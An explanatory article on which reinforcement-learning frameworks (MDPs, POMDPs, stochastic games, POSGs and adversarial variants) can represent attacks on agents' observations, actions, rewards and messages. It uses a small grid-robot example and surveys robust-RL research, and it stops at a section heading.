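# Which reinforcement-learning frameworks can represent adversarial attacks on agents

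## What do the frameworks contain, and when does one represent an attack?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting, observing what follows and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers have used it for board games and video games, and now apply it to driving, power networks and the defence of computer systems. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with such an agent by falsifying its sensor readings, overriding its motors, tampering with its messages, or playing against it in a way its training did not prepare it for. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems of several agents, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) trace much of the work on falsified readings to a 2017 experiment that changed the agent's input at every time step.

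Computing the best attack or defence requires a mathematical description of the situation. The field uses a handful of frameworks for this, each made up of a short list of components such as a set of states or a reward function. These components affect which attacks a framework can easily represent. For example, there is no obvious way to represent an opponent in a framework with a single decision-maker, or a forged reading in one where the agent always sees the true state.

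Here, the victim is the agent under attack. The attacker is whoever alters the victim's interaction with its environment, or acts in that environment to harm the victim.

### A robot on a grid

A robot moves on a grid with two rows and three columns. From left to right, cells 1, 2 and 3 form the top row, and cells 4, 5 and 6 form the bottom row. The robot starts in cell 1 and has to reach a charging station in cell 6. Cell 5 is a hole, so the only way there is right, right, down.

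The robot is the agent. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves in the four directions. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot stays where it is if the move fails or is into a wall. The robot earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 6 and nothing elsewhere, and the run ends when it reaches the charging station or the hole.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities of actions. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and that number is the value: the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, sets how much less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

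$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big].$$

When the robot moves down from cell 3, it collects its reward with probability 0.8 and stays in cell 3 for another step with probability 0.2, so $V(3)=0.8+0.2\times0.9\times V(3)$, which gives 0.976. The same calculation gives 0.857 for cell 2 and 0.752 for the starting cell. An attacker who wants the robot to fail tries to lower the starting cell's value towards zero. The slip, the discount and the values for cells 3 and 2 come from a corridor example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. The corridor in that example has no hole.

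### The five tuples

The robot's situation as it stands is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its formal definition is the tuple

$$(S,\;A,\;T,\;R,\;\gamma,\;b_0),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the reward function and $b_0$ the probability distribution of the starting state. The agent sees the state, and the transition probabilities never change. Under those conditions a Markovian policy, meaning one that uses only the current state and no memory, can do as well as any policy at all.

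Now fog the robot's camera. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two components:

$$(S,\;A,\;O,\;T,\;Z,\;R,\;\gamma,\;b_0).$$

$O$ is a set of observations, and $Z(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when action $a$ has brought it to state $s'$. The robot no longer knows its cell and has only the camera's output. Since one observation may be misleading, remembering earlier ones helps, and the natural policy is history-dependent, meaning it may use everything the agent has observed and done so far. The probabilities in $Z$ are fixed, like those in $T$, and much of the later argument depends on this.

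Put a second robot on the grid instead, one that wants the first to fail. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, supplied the framework for this, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is the tuple

$$(N,\;S,\;\{A_i\},\;T,\;\{R_i\},\;\gamma,\;b_0).$$

$N$ is the set of agents, each with its own action set $A_i$ and reward function $R_i$. All agents see the state and choose their actions at the same time, and the transition depends on the joint action. If there are two agents and $R_2=-R_1$, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains whatever the other loses.

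Two robots that work for the same owner need something else. In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several agents receive separate observations but earn one shared reward:

$$(N,\;S,\;\{A_i\},\;\{O_i\},\;T,\;Z,\;R,\;\gamma,\;b_0).$$

Here $Z$ gives the probability of a joint observation, with one part for each agent. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) emphasises that each agent has to act on its own local information, even though its choice affects everyone. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the model can capture only cooperative behaviour because it has only one reward.

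A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) replaces the single $R$ in that tuple with a separate $R_i$ for each agent. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, gives an equivalent definition that uses one function for the probability of the next state and joint observation together.

The POSG is the most general of the five frameworks, and the other four are special cases of it. A POSG with a single agent is a POMDP. With equal rewards, $R_1=R_2=\dots=R_n$, it is a Dec-POMDP, which is how *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines that model. If every agent observes the state itself, it is a stochastic game, and a stochastic game with one agent is an MDP. Garrido-Merchán states these inclusions as a proposition and adds that neither the Dec-POMDP nor the stochastic game contains the other. They overlap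 only where several agents share a reward and all see the state. Of the five, therefore, only the POSG can represent two agents with both different rewards and different observations.

| Framework | Second decision-maker | Separate reward | Hidden state | Message channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | no | no | no | no |
| POMDP | no | no | yes | no |
| Dec-POMDP | yes | no | yes | only as actions and observations |
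| Stochastic game | yes | yes | no | only as actions that change the state |
| POSG | yes | yes | yes | only as actions and observations |

None of the tuples has a component for messages, so a paper that models communication between robots has to make sending a message one of the sender's actions and include the message in the receiver's observation. This is usually harmless, but one paper can represent an attack on a radio link as a changed action while another represents the same attack as a changed observation.

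### Where an attacker can interfere

An attack surface is the part of the interaction that the attacker can change. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies four attack surfaces by dividing a time step into the points when something passes between victim and environment.

A state attack changes the environment's state at the start of the step. For example, the attacker might push the robot from cell 3 back to cell 2. The robot is then actually in cell 2, so its reading, reward and next position all depend on that cell.

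Then the reading arrives. In an observation attack the robot stays in cell 2 while its sensor reports cell 3; the robot moves down, as it should in cell 3, and drops into the hole. The grid itself has not changed. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about image-based agents: the true next state still depends on the true current state and the action, and the attacker does damage only through the choice the agent makes. (The literature often labels this a "state perturbation", which invites confusion with the shove.)

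An action attack changes the victim's action after the victim has chosen it. For example, the robot chooses to move right, but its motors move it down. A reward attack comes after the action and changes the reward the victim receives, say from 1 to 0 at the charging station. This doesn't change the behavior of a robot that has finished learning and no longer uses its rewards, but a robot that is still learning may conclude that the charging station is worthless.

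McMahan and colleagues limit the attacker to a set of feasible manipulations at each moment, because some changes are physically impossible and others would arouse suspicion. On the grid, for example, the attacker might be able to make the sensor confuse cells 2 and 3 but not cells 1 and 6. They also give the attacker its own reward function, $g(s,a,r)$. If $g=-r$, the attacker tries to minimize the victim's reward. If $g=1$ whenever the victim's action matches some target policy, and 0 otherwise, the attacker tries to steer the victim toward that policy.

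*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses two terms that help relate these surfaces to the tuples. To perturb is to change one element of a step, such as a reading or an action, while to alter is to change a component of the victim's POMDP. Perturbing readings alters the observation function $Z$. Perturbing states or actions alters the transition function $T$, because from the victim's side the same action now leads to a different state.

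In multi-agent systems, messages are an additional attack surface. Standen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who intercepts and rewrites a message between teammates from one who sends a new message. The rewritten message has the advantage of coming from a trusted source, but the attacker must first gain control of the channel.

Standen and colleagues also describe an attacker who tampers with nothing. For example, a second robot that is allowed on the grid could use only legal moves to park in cell 3 and stop the first robot from ever getting across. They call these attacks "natural adversarial examples". The best-known cases come from competitive games, where researchers froze a trained player and then trained an opponent to find situations it handled badly. They describe this as the most feasible attack in their survey, because the attacker only needs to be able to act, but also the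 least effective. Formally, the attacker is another player, and so is an attacker who composes new messages, since sending a message is also a legal action. The other attackers in this list override something that the rules leave to the environment, the victim or a teammate.

### Three meanings of "represents an attack"

Researchers use "represent an attack" in at least three ways, so two people can agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about whether an MDP represents an attack.

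The strictest meaning is explicit representation, which requires the framework's definition to have a named component for the attacker or for what the attacker changes. A state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) qualifies because it adds to the MDP tuple a function $B$ that lists, for each true state $s$, the states $B(s)$ that an attacker may show the agent instead. A stochastic game qualifies in the example of the robot parked in cell 3, since that robot is one of the agents in $N$ and has its own reward. A plain MDP has no such component, and for this reason Standen and colleagues conclude that MDPs, POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs cannot represent any attack.

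A looser meaning allows the attacker to disappear into the probabilities. This works for a fixed attacker, one whose rule is settled in advance and does not respond to the victim's policy. Let $b$ stand for the attacker's move and $\nu(b\mid s)$ for the probability that it makes that move in state $s$. Averaging over the attacker's moves gives ordinary transition probabilities,

$$\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\nu(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

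and averaging the rewards in the same way completes an ordinary MDP. Suppose someone has rigged the robot's motors so that, in cell 2, a command to go right comes out as "down" one time in four. The command then carries the robot to cell 3 with probability 0.6, into the hole with probability 0.2, and nowhere with probability 0.2. That is just a nastier grid. Its starting cell is worth 0.564 instead of 0.752, and the robot can plan for it without any notion that an enemy exists.

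Garrido-Merchán proves the general version for stochastic games. If all the other agents follow fixed stationary policies, the remaining agent faces an MDP whose optimal policy is its best response to them. If the others have internal memory that the remaining agent cannot see, it faces a POMDP instead. The result is exact, but it no longer holds once the others start to adapt.

A strategic attacker chooses its rule in response to the victim's policy, in order to reach its own goal. Suppose an attacker swaps the sensor's reports of cells 2 and 3. If the swap is a fixed rule, it is a table of observation probabilities, which a POMDP can represent, and a robot that knows about the swap can reverse it. But a strategic attacker would then stop swapping, and the robot would walk into the hole because it was correcting a truthful sensor. No single table describes an attacker that changes its rule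 in this way. According to *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026), a standard POMDP cannot capture the worst case because its observation probabilities are fixed, whereas here they depend on the attacker's policy.

There is still a way to fit a strategic attacker into a framework whose definition has no component made for it. An equivalent encoding rewrites the attack problem as another framework in such a way that matching policies earn the same values. Kaplowitz and colleagues do this for the SA-MDP. They want to use an existing solution method for POSGs in which one player sees everything and the other sees only observations, but that method requires both players to move at once, and in an SA-MDP the attacker picks the reading before the victim acts. So they cut each time step in two. In the first half only the attacker's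 choice counts and the victim makes a dummy move; in the second half it is the other way round. Twice as many steps would discount the rewards twice as heavily, so they use $\sqrt{\gamma}$ as the discount factor and divide each reward by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. A reward from the original step $t$ now falls at half-step $2t+1$ and counts for

$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{\,2t+1}\cdot\frac{R}{\sqrt{\gamma}}=\gamma^{t}R,$$

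exactly as before. A solution of the new game translates back into a solution of the old one.

Garrido-Merchán calls this relation an exact reduction and distinguishes it from a structural analogy, in which two models look alike but solutions to one do not carry over to the other. The standard example of such an analogy is a learning agent that treats other learning agents as part of its environment. That treatment is accurate only while the other agents stay fixed, and during training they all change at once.

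An encoding is also only as accurate as its description of the attack. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, study POMDPs whose transition probabilities are uncertain and treat "nature" as an opponent who picks them to hurt the agent. They match each such problem to a POSG with the same value. The game depends on whether nature must stick to its first choice and on who moves first, and changing either assumption can change the optimal value. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes a drift of unknown but constant strength, while wind can change from one moment to the next. Anyone who says that a POSG "represents" the attack on the drone therefore has to specify which kind of disturbance they mean.

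### Three problems that share a name

Papers on adversarial reinforcement learning also solve different problems under similar titles. $V(\pi,\nu)$ is the victim's value when the victim follows policy $\pi$ and the attacker follows $\nu$. Suppose the attacker can make the sensor report either cell 2 or cell 3 whenever the robot is in one of those two cells, and the sensor reports the correct cell everywhere else.

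One problem is to find the best attack on a frozen victim, $\min_{\nu}V(\bar\pi,\nu)$, where the bar marks a fixed policy. Our robot acts on its sensor reading, so if the attacker reports cell 3 when the robot is in cell 2, the value of the starting cell falls from 0.752 to 0. Only the attacker chooses a policy, so this is a problem with one decision-maker. An attacker with a goal other than the victim's failure maximises its own reward $g$ instead.

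The reverse problem is to find the best reply to a known attack, $\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\bar\nu)$. It also has one decision-maker, this time the victim. If the attacker always swaps the two reports, a robot that swaps them back recovers the full 0.752. But such a reply may be worthless against any other attacker behavior, and this robot scores 0 if the attacker tells the truth.

The best defence against the worst attack is

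$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}V(\pi,\nu),$$

in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then picks whatever hurts it most. Schott and colleagues take a max-min problem of this form as their general statement of robust training. Both sides are now free to choose, and neither can vanish into the other's probabilities.

For a robot without memory, the grid is small enough to work this out by hand. Any report of cell 2 or cell 3 may be false, so the robot can do no better than treat the two reports alike, even though it should go right in cell 2 and down in cell 3. Its best option is to choose at random, going right about 74% of the time and down the rest, which guarantees 0.413 from the start. A robot with memory can do better. When the sensor first reports something other than "cell 1", the robot must have just entered cell 2, because no other cell lies to the right of cell 1. It can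 then go right twice, to allow for a slip, and down from then on, ignoring the sensor. This plan guarantees 0.666 whatever the attacker reports.

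## Why do some researchers say that an MDP, POMDP or Dec-POMDP can represent no attack?

The claim comes from a survey by Standen and colleagues, who rate eight frameworks against five kinds of attack in a table. They released a preprint in January 2023, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published a later version in January 2025. The ratings below are from the preprint.

### How the survey chose its papers

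Standen and colleagues searched ten conferences on machine learning, multi-agent systems and computer security for work since 2010. Two search strings returned 160 and 88 papers, and a search for papers citing three well-known works returned 147. The total was 350 rather than 395, presumably because the searches overlapped. Screening left 85 papers, and the final set has 57.

Two of the screening rules affect what the table can show. A paper had to deal with attacks at execution time, after the victim has finished learning, which helps explain why the table has no column for tampering with rewards. It also had to contain an experiment. This excluded purely theoretical work, such as a proof that some attack problem is equivalent to an MDP.

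The survey sorts attacks by "attack vector", meaning the way the attacker gets at the victim:

- Observation perturbation (false readings) dominates the literature, and the survey's appendix lists 32 such attacks.
- Action perturbation (overridden actions) appears in five papers, mostly on simulated robots.
- Communication perturbation (rewritten messages) appears in two papers.
- Malicious communications (new messages from the attacker) also appear in two.
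- Natural adversarial examples (legal moves only) appear in six.

An attacker who directly shoves the robot from one cell to another has no vector of its own here.

### The verdicts

Three of the eight frameworks are MDPs with an attacker added. In the SA-MDP, the attacker falsifies the states the victim sees. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), it sometimes acts in the victim's place, and in the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), it adds a limited disturbance to the victim's action.

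| Framework | Observation perturbation | Action perturbation | Communication perturbation | Malicious communications | Natural adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | no | no | no | no | no |
| POMDP | no | no | no | no | no |
| Dec-POMDP | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stochastic game | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| POSG | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| PR-MDP | no | yes | no | no | no |
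| NR-MDP | no | yes | no | no | no |
| SA-MDP | yes | no | no | no | no |

Only seven of the forty entries are "yes", and the column for communication perturbation has none.

Standen and colleagues argue that an MDP cannot model an attack by an adversary because it doesn't contain one. A POMDP adds hidden state but still has no adversary. A Dec-POMDP has other agents, but without a competing reward none of them has a motive to attack. In a stochastic game or a POSG, an agent can have a competing reward, and can then harm another agent through its moves or, if the modeller counts sending a message as an action, through its messages.

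The survey also notes that the plain MDP is the most common framework in this literature, even though every entry in the MDP's row is "no", and cites 30 papers that use it. The appendix lists the MDP as the framework for 19 of the 32 observation attacks and five of the seven action attacks. Four of the observation attacks have no framework listed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, says instead that most works adopt the POMDP, and uses it too. The two surveys cover different papers, so both could be right. On the strict view, the difference matters little because neither framework includes an attacker.

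Many papers study attacks in a framework that supposedly can't represent them, probably because they use the MDP to describe the victim's task and describe the attacker separately, in prose or as an algorithm. The survey's examples of malicious communications fit this explanation. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, froze its policy, and then trained a further agent to maximise its own reward by sending messages to the team. The survey lists this work under the Dec-POMDP, which can't represent that agent's separate reward. It lists the other attack, in which colluding vehicles feed data to a traffic-signal controller, under the MDP, and a defence against malicious messages under the Dec-POMDP. None of the three uses a stochastic game or a POSG, the only frameworks with a "yes" in the malicious communications column.

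### How little it takes to change a verdict

In the earlier example, the robot's rigged motors sometimes turn "right" into "down" in cell 2. When the sabotage is averaged into the transition function $T$, the robot faces an ordinary MDP, and the table has five "no" entries for MDPs.

The modeller can instead leave $T$ as it was for unsabotaged motors and add two components: an operator $v$ that replaces the robot's action with "down" in cell 2 and changes nothing elsewhere, and a probability $\alpha=0.25$ that the replacement happens. This is a PR-MDP, which the survey defines as $(S,A,T,R,v,\alpha)$, and it gets a "yes" for action perturbation. But the two versions differ only in where the modeller wrote down the sabotage. The robot's best plan is the same in both, and so is the value of the starting cell, 0.564.

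The table therefore makes sense only as a test of whether a framework represents attacks explicitly. Even then, the reasons that Standen and colleagues give are not quite consistent. They reject the Dec-POMDP because it lacks a competing reward, but they accept the SA-MDP, which also lacks one. Their SA-MDP is the tuple $(S,A,T,R,v)$, where $v$ maps the true state to the state the victim sees and $R$ is the only reward.

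All forty entries fit the rule that a framework can represent an attack if it has either a player with its own reward or an operator that overrides a particular part of the interaction. Such a player may attack through legal moves or messages, while an operator only allows attacks on the part it overrides. The MDP, POMDP and Dec-POMDP have neither, so under this rule they can represent no attack. None of the eight frameworks has an operator on messages, which explains the empty column.

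This rule also explains why the table has a "no" for observation perturbation in a POSG. Observations in a POSG depend on everyone's actions, so a modeller can let the attacker's action determine what the victim sees. The half-step construction by Kaplowitz and colleagues does this and preserves the values exactly. A POSG can therefore encode the attack, and the "no" is defensible only if it means that the definition of a POSG does not explicitly distinguish a genuine observation from its falsified replacement.

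### The paper that models message attacks

The preprint's verdict on rewritten messages seems inconsistent with its own tables of defences. Standen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, only the two frameworks they propose, both extensions of the POSG, can model communication perturbation. But two of their tables list a paper by Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) as a defence against such perturbation, and give its framework as "Dec-POMDP-Com", a Dec-POMDP with communication added. The table of verdicts has no row for this framework.

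The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the Dec-POMDP-Com describes only the victims, a team whose members can talk to each other. Xue and colleagues add the attacker by formulating the attack and defence as a two-player zero-sum game. Standen and colleagues could fairly reply that the Dec-POMDP-Com contains no attacker, but they can't also say that the literature had no way to model the attack.

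They make the point more clearly in later work. The 2025 journal version of the survey contains a framework called the Adversarial POSG, which Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) adapt in *Finding the Weakest Link* to attacks that rewrite the messages reaching a single agent. They divide the adapted framework's fourteen components into eight "environmental" and six "adversarial" ones. In the short conference version, they define the eight environmental components as a Dec-POMDP with communication, citing Xue and colleagues.

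They take a framework from the family that "can represent no attack", add six components, and get one that represents an attack on messages. None of the six is a competing reward, so a modeller can represent an attack without one, although the lack of one counted against the Dec-POMDP in 2023. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) instead extends the Dec-POMDP to a game in which the adversary has one of a continuum of types, each with a different objective, and the team does not know which type it faces.

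### What the strict reading is good for

The table's distinctions are useful even if one added symbol can change a "no" to a "yes", because there are good reasons to define the attacker explicitly.

One reason is that including an attack in the transition probabilities loses information. Someone who sees only the rigged robot's altered transition function can work out its best policy, but can't tell whether the motors are sabotaged or the floor is slippery. They also can't tell how much the attacker changed an action, because that requires knowing both the original action and the altered one. An explicit attack operator represents both, which gives a clear meaning to a limit on the size of the change and to the question of how well the robot would do if the attack stopped.

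Another reason is that the label "MDP" doesn't distinguish between very different attacks. Some observation attacks occur at every time step, while others occur only when the victim's estimate of a state or an action passes a threshold. Some alter the whole image slightly, and others alter a small patch of it heavily. Two papers can both model the problem as an MDP and differ on all of this. A defence that works in one may then fail in the other for reasons that neither formal model shows. This matters in practice because Standen and colleagues found that researchers test many defences only against the attack each was designed to stop.

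The six adversarial components in *Finding the Weakest Link* work as a checklist for stating a threat model, that is, an account of what the attacker can do:

| Component | What the author has to specify |
|---|---|
| $v^m$ | how the attacker changes a message |
| $\Theta^m$ | how likely it is to attack at a given time step |
| $\Delta^m$ | how far a changed message may be from the original |
| $\Sigma_a$ | which agent is the victim |
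| $\Sigma_m$ | which of the victim's incoming messages change |
| $k$ | how many of them change |

Listing these choices separately also lets researchers vary them one at a time. Earlier attacks on messages either picked the messages in advance without regard to their effect, or targeted systems so small that there was only one message to change. Standen and colleagues instead rank the incoming messages by how much a small change in each would affect the victim's choice of action, and attack the top $k$. When they replaced this rule with a random choice and changed nothing else, the ranked version did as well or better in almost all the scenarios they tested. The full attack, which also has rules for choosing the victim and the timing, had the greatest impact in half of thirty scenarios, and in those it improved on the baseline attacks by 42% on average. An experiment like this doesn't need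 a fourteen-part tuple, but the tuple makes it obvious which part changed.

A plain MDP can still be used to classify some attacks. An earlier survey by Ilahi and colleagues grouped attacks by the part of the MDP they target, such as the state, action or reward. Wu and colleagues similarly sort them by whether they perturb the state, action, reward or model. These schemes use the MDP to describe the victim's situation, so it doesn't need to contain an attacker. Standen and colleagues object that the scheme of Ilahi and colleagues has no category for attacks that exist only among several agents, such as those on messages. That is a fair criticism of a single-agent scheme, and a better argument for a larger framework than the lack of an adversary in an MDP.

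Even the explicit tuples leave out much of a threat model. The survey lists the attacker's goal and its knowledge of the victim in columns separate from the framework's. The 2026 paper likewise states in prose that the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's system and wants to do damage without being noticed. The paper's message operator $v^m$ is a function from messages to messages, and the tuple doesn't specify whether the attacker would choose a different function if the victims changed their policy. A framework can therefore pass the strict test without distinguishing a fixed attacker from a strategic one.

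## What can an MDP represent when one side is fixed?

Only one side makes decisions when an agent seeks the best reply to a fixed, known attack, or when an attacker seeks the best attack on a victim whose policy is fixed. An ordinary MDP can often represent either problem and preserve its values exactly.

### Fixing the attacker

As with the rigged motors, a modeller can average a fixed attacker's rule into the transition probabilities and rewards. If $\nu(a'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment receives $a'$ when the victim chose $a$ in state $s$, the altered transition function is

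$$T'(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}\nu(a'\mid s,a)\,T(s'\mid s,a').$$

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the robot so that, in cell 2, it swaps the commands "right" and "down" three times in four. A "right" command now takes the robot to cell 3 with probability $0.25\times0.8=0.2$ and into the hole with probability $0.75\times0.8=0.6$. A "down" command takes it to cell 3 with probability 0.6 and into the hole with probability 0.2. A robot that keeps its old plan earns 0.188 from the starting cell, while one that plans with $T'$ commands "down" in cell 2 and earns 0.564.

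A fixed rule for shoving the robot from cell to cell also becomes part of $T'$. False readings are different, because the victim no longer sees the state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that a fixed attacker who acts on the environment leaves the victim with an MDP, while one who falsifies observations leaves it with a POMDP, which is harder to solve.

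The result also holds for teams. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a Dec-POMDP, adds fixed attackers on both observations and actions, and proves that the team's policy has the same value in another Dec-POMDP with altered dynamics. Standard training algorithms therefore work on the altered problem without modification.

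All of this depends on $\nu$ being a function of the current state and action. Suppose the attacker jams the motors the first time the robot issues a command in cell 2, and never again. The effect of "right" in cell 2 now depends on what happened earlier, so the cell alone is not enough to predict the next step. Adding a yes-or-no entry to the state for whether the jam has happened fixes this. The robot can track that entry itself, and the result is an ordinary MDP in which the start state has value 0.677. But if the attacker tosses a coin before the run to decide whether to attack at all, the robot can't see the outcome, so it faces a POMDP.

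An adaptive attacker is harder to represent as an MDP because its rule depends on the victim's policy. Each policy $\pi$ has its own altered transition function $T'_\pi$, and switching to a policy that is optimal in one of these MDPs may lead the attacker to create a different one. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) includes an experiment with this structure. A learner repeatedly chooses one of six fixed rules for recognising images of digits, and the adversary shifts the mix of digits towards those that the learner's recent rules recognise worst. Judging a rule by its performance on the current mix would be misleading, so the paper compares the learner with the best single rule, evaluating each rule on the mix it would eventually bring about.

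Even this adversary fits into an MDP if it adapts in a known, unchanging way, because it is then a fixed attacker with memory. It responds to the learner's last four rules, so the state can contain those four rules and the action can be the choice of the next rule. The construction fails if the attacker can change how it responds.

If the victim doesn't know $\nu$, it can't write down $T'$. It can still learn a good policy by trial and error in the attacked environment, provided the attacker is present during training and doesn't change its rule.

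### Fixing the victim

Now freeze the victim and let the attacker choose. Zhang and colleagues treat the case where the attacker can only falsify the state that the victim sees. Using a lemma from their earlier work on the SA-MDP, they merge the victim with its environment. The attacker's "action" is the false state $\hat s$ that it reports, and the next state has probability

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

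The victim chooses its action from the reported state $\hat s$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, and a large penalty rules out reports outside the allowed set $B(s)$. An MDP has an optimal policy under mild conditions, so a worst possible attack exists and standard algorithms can search for it.

On simulated walking robots, earlier strong attacks made the robot stop moving, which left it with a small positive reward. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained made it run in the wrong direction and collect a large negative reward. Training this attacker doesn't require access to the victim's network or gradients, because the victim is part of the environment and the attacker only has to run it.

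*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to physical systems that rely on machine learning. Its transition function has one term for when the attacker changes the defender's action and another for when the defender acts as usual, with probabilities $P(a\mid s)$ that the attacker knows. The MDP is meant for an attacker with limited influence over many steps. An attacker who needs only one step is looking for an ordinary adversarial example, an input altered to fool a classifier, and one who fully controls every action is looking for the shortest path to a bad state.

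### Four moments in one time step

McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to all four attack surfaces at once. They call the result a meta-MDP, since its "environment" is the whole interaction between the victim and the real environment. Each time step becomes four moments, and the attacker moves at every one of them:

| Moment | Meta-state | Attacker's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
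| 1 | $s$ | a state $s^\dagger$ from $B(s)$ | the environment produces an observation $o$ from $s^\dagger$ |
| 2 | $(s,o)$ | an observation $o^\dagger$ from $B(s,o)$ | the victim picks $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid o^\dagger)$ |
| 3 | $(s,o,a)$ | an action $a^\dagger$ from $B(s,o,a)$ | the environment produces a reward $r$ |
| 4 | $(s,o,a,r)$ | a reward $r^\dagger$ from $B(s,o,a,r)$ | the next state $s'$ arrives |

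After each choice, the altered item replaces the original in the meta-state. The meta-state has to grow during the step because later choices can depend on earlier items. At moment 3, for example, the attacker needs to know which action it can override, and the set of allowed overrides may also depend on the state and the observation. At the end of the step, the attacker can forget everything except $s'$.

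The modeller switches off an attack surface by allowing only the true value there. Suppose the attacker can only make the robot mistake cell 2 for cell 3, or the reverse. If the robot is in cell 2, the attacker can only leave it there at moment 1. At moment 2 the meta-state is (cell 2, reading 2), and the attacker changes the reading to 3. The robot, whose policy is fixed, responds with "down". The attacker can change nothing at moments 3 and 4, and the next state is the hole with probability 0.8.

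The attacker collects its reward $g(s,a,r^\dagger)$ only at moment 4. Discounting by $\gamma$ at every moment would discount each step four times, so McMahan and colleagues use $\gamma^{1/4}$, for which $(\gamma^{1/4})^{4t}=\gamma^t$. Strictly, if the count starts at zero, the reward for step $t$ arrives at moment $4t+3$ and carries an extra factor of $\gamma^{3/4}$, about 0.92 on the robot's grid. This factor is the same for every attack, so it doesn't affect which attack is best. Dividing the rewards by it, as Kaplowitz and colleagues do in their two-part version, would make the values match exactly.

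### Why the best attack is cheap to compute

Splitting the step adds states, but not very many. The robot's grid has 6 cells, 6 readings, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards, which makes

$$6+6\cdot 6+6\cdot 6\cdot 4+6\cdot 6\cdot 4\cdot 2=474$$

meta-states. In general the number grows as a product of the sizes of the original sets, and is therefore polynomial in the size of the original problem. Known algorithms solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size, so the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time as well. The one condition is that there are finitely many possible rewards, or that the attacker leaves rewards alone. The optimal attack also needs no randomness, since every such MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

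An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn by interacting with them, and McMahan and colleagues show that the number of samples it needs is also polynomial. They also cover environments with too many states to list, if the transition probabilities are linear in a moderate number of features. The formula of Zhang and colleagues loses this linearity because it multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's transition function, and a product of two linear functions isn't linear. The meta-MDP's four moments avoid this problem because only one of the two functions applies at each moment.

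These results assume a victim without memory. If the victim uses its history, the attacker has to include the victim's memory in the meta-state. McMahan and colleagues do this and still get a polynomial bound, but it is polynomial in the size of the victim's policy written as a table from histories to actions. For a robot that remembers its last ten readings, that table covers $6^{10}$ possible histories, about 60 million, so the bound can still be very large.

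*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, November 2026) gives an idea of how much the victim's memory matters. Its experiment placed agents on a 5×5 grid with a prize worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per move. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. One type of defender kept a list of all the cells it might be in, given its history, and chose the action with the best worst case over that list. It averaged a return of −159 against trained attackers who saw only its true cell, and −435 against attackers who also saw its list. With no attacker, it averaged −687, because its caution often kept it from finishing before the 1,000-step limit.

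The paper describes the attacker's problem as an MDP whose state is the true cell, which would be correct for a defender without memory. This defender's next action also depends on its list, so the attackers who saw only the cell faced a POMDP. Anyone who tested the defender only against those attackers would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

The experiment also shows that an exact MDP doesn't guarantee that training will find its solution. On average, even the attackers that saw the list did less damage than they could have done by always reporting the true cell. Venkatesh and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train three attackers against each type of defender, each with a different random seed. Against ordinary Q-learning, a standard method with no defence, the three attackers' average results had a standard deviation of 158. They cannot all have been close to the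 worst case, and a researcher who trained only one attacker would not know whether it was.

### The 10×10 grid

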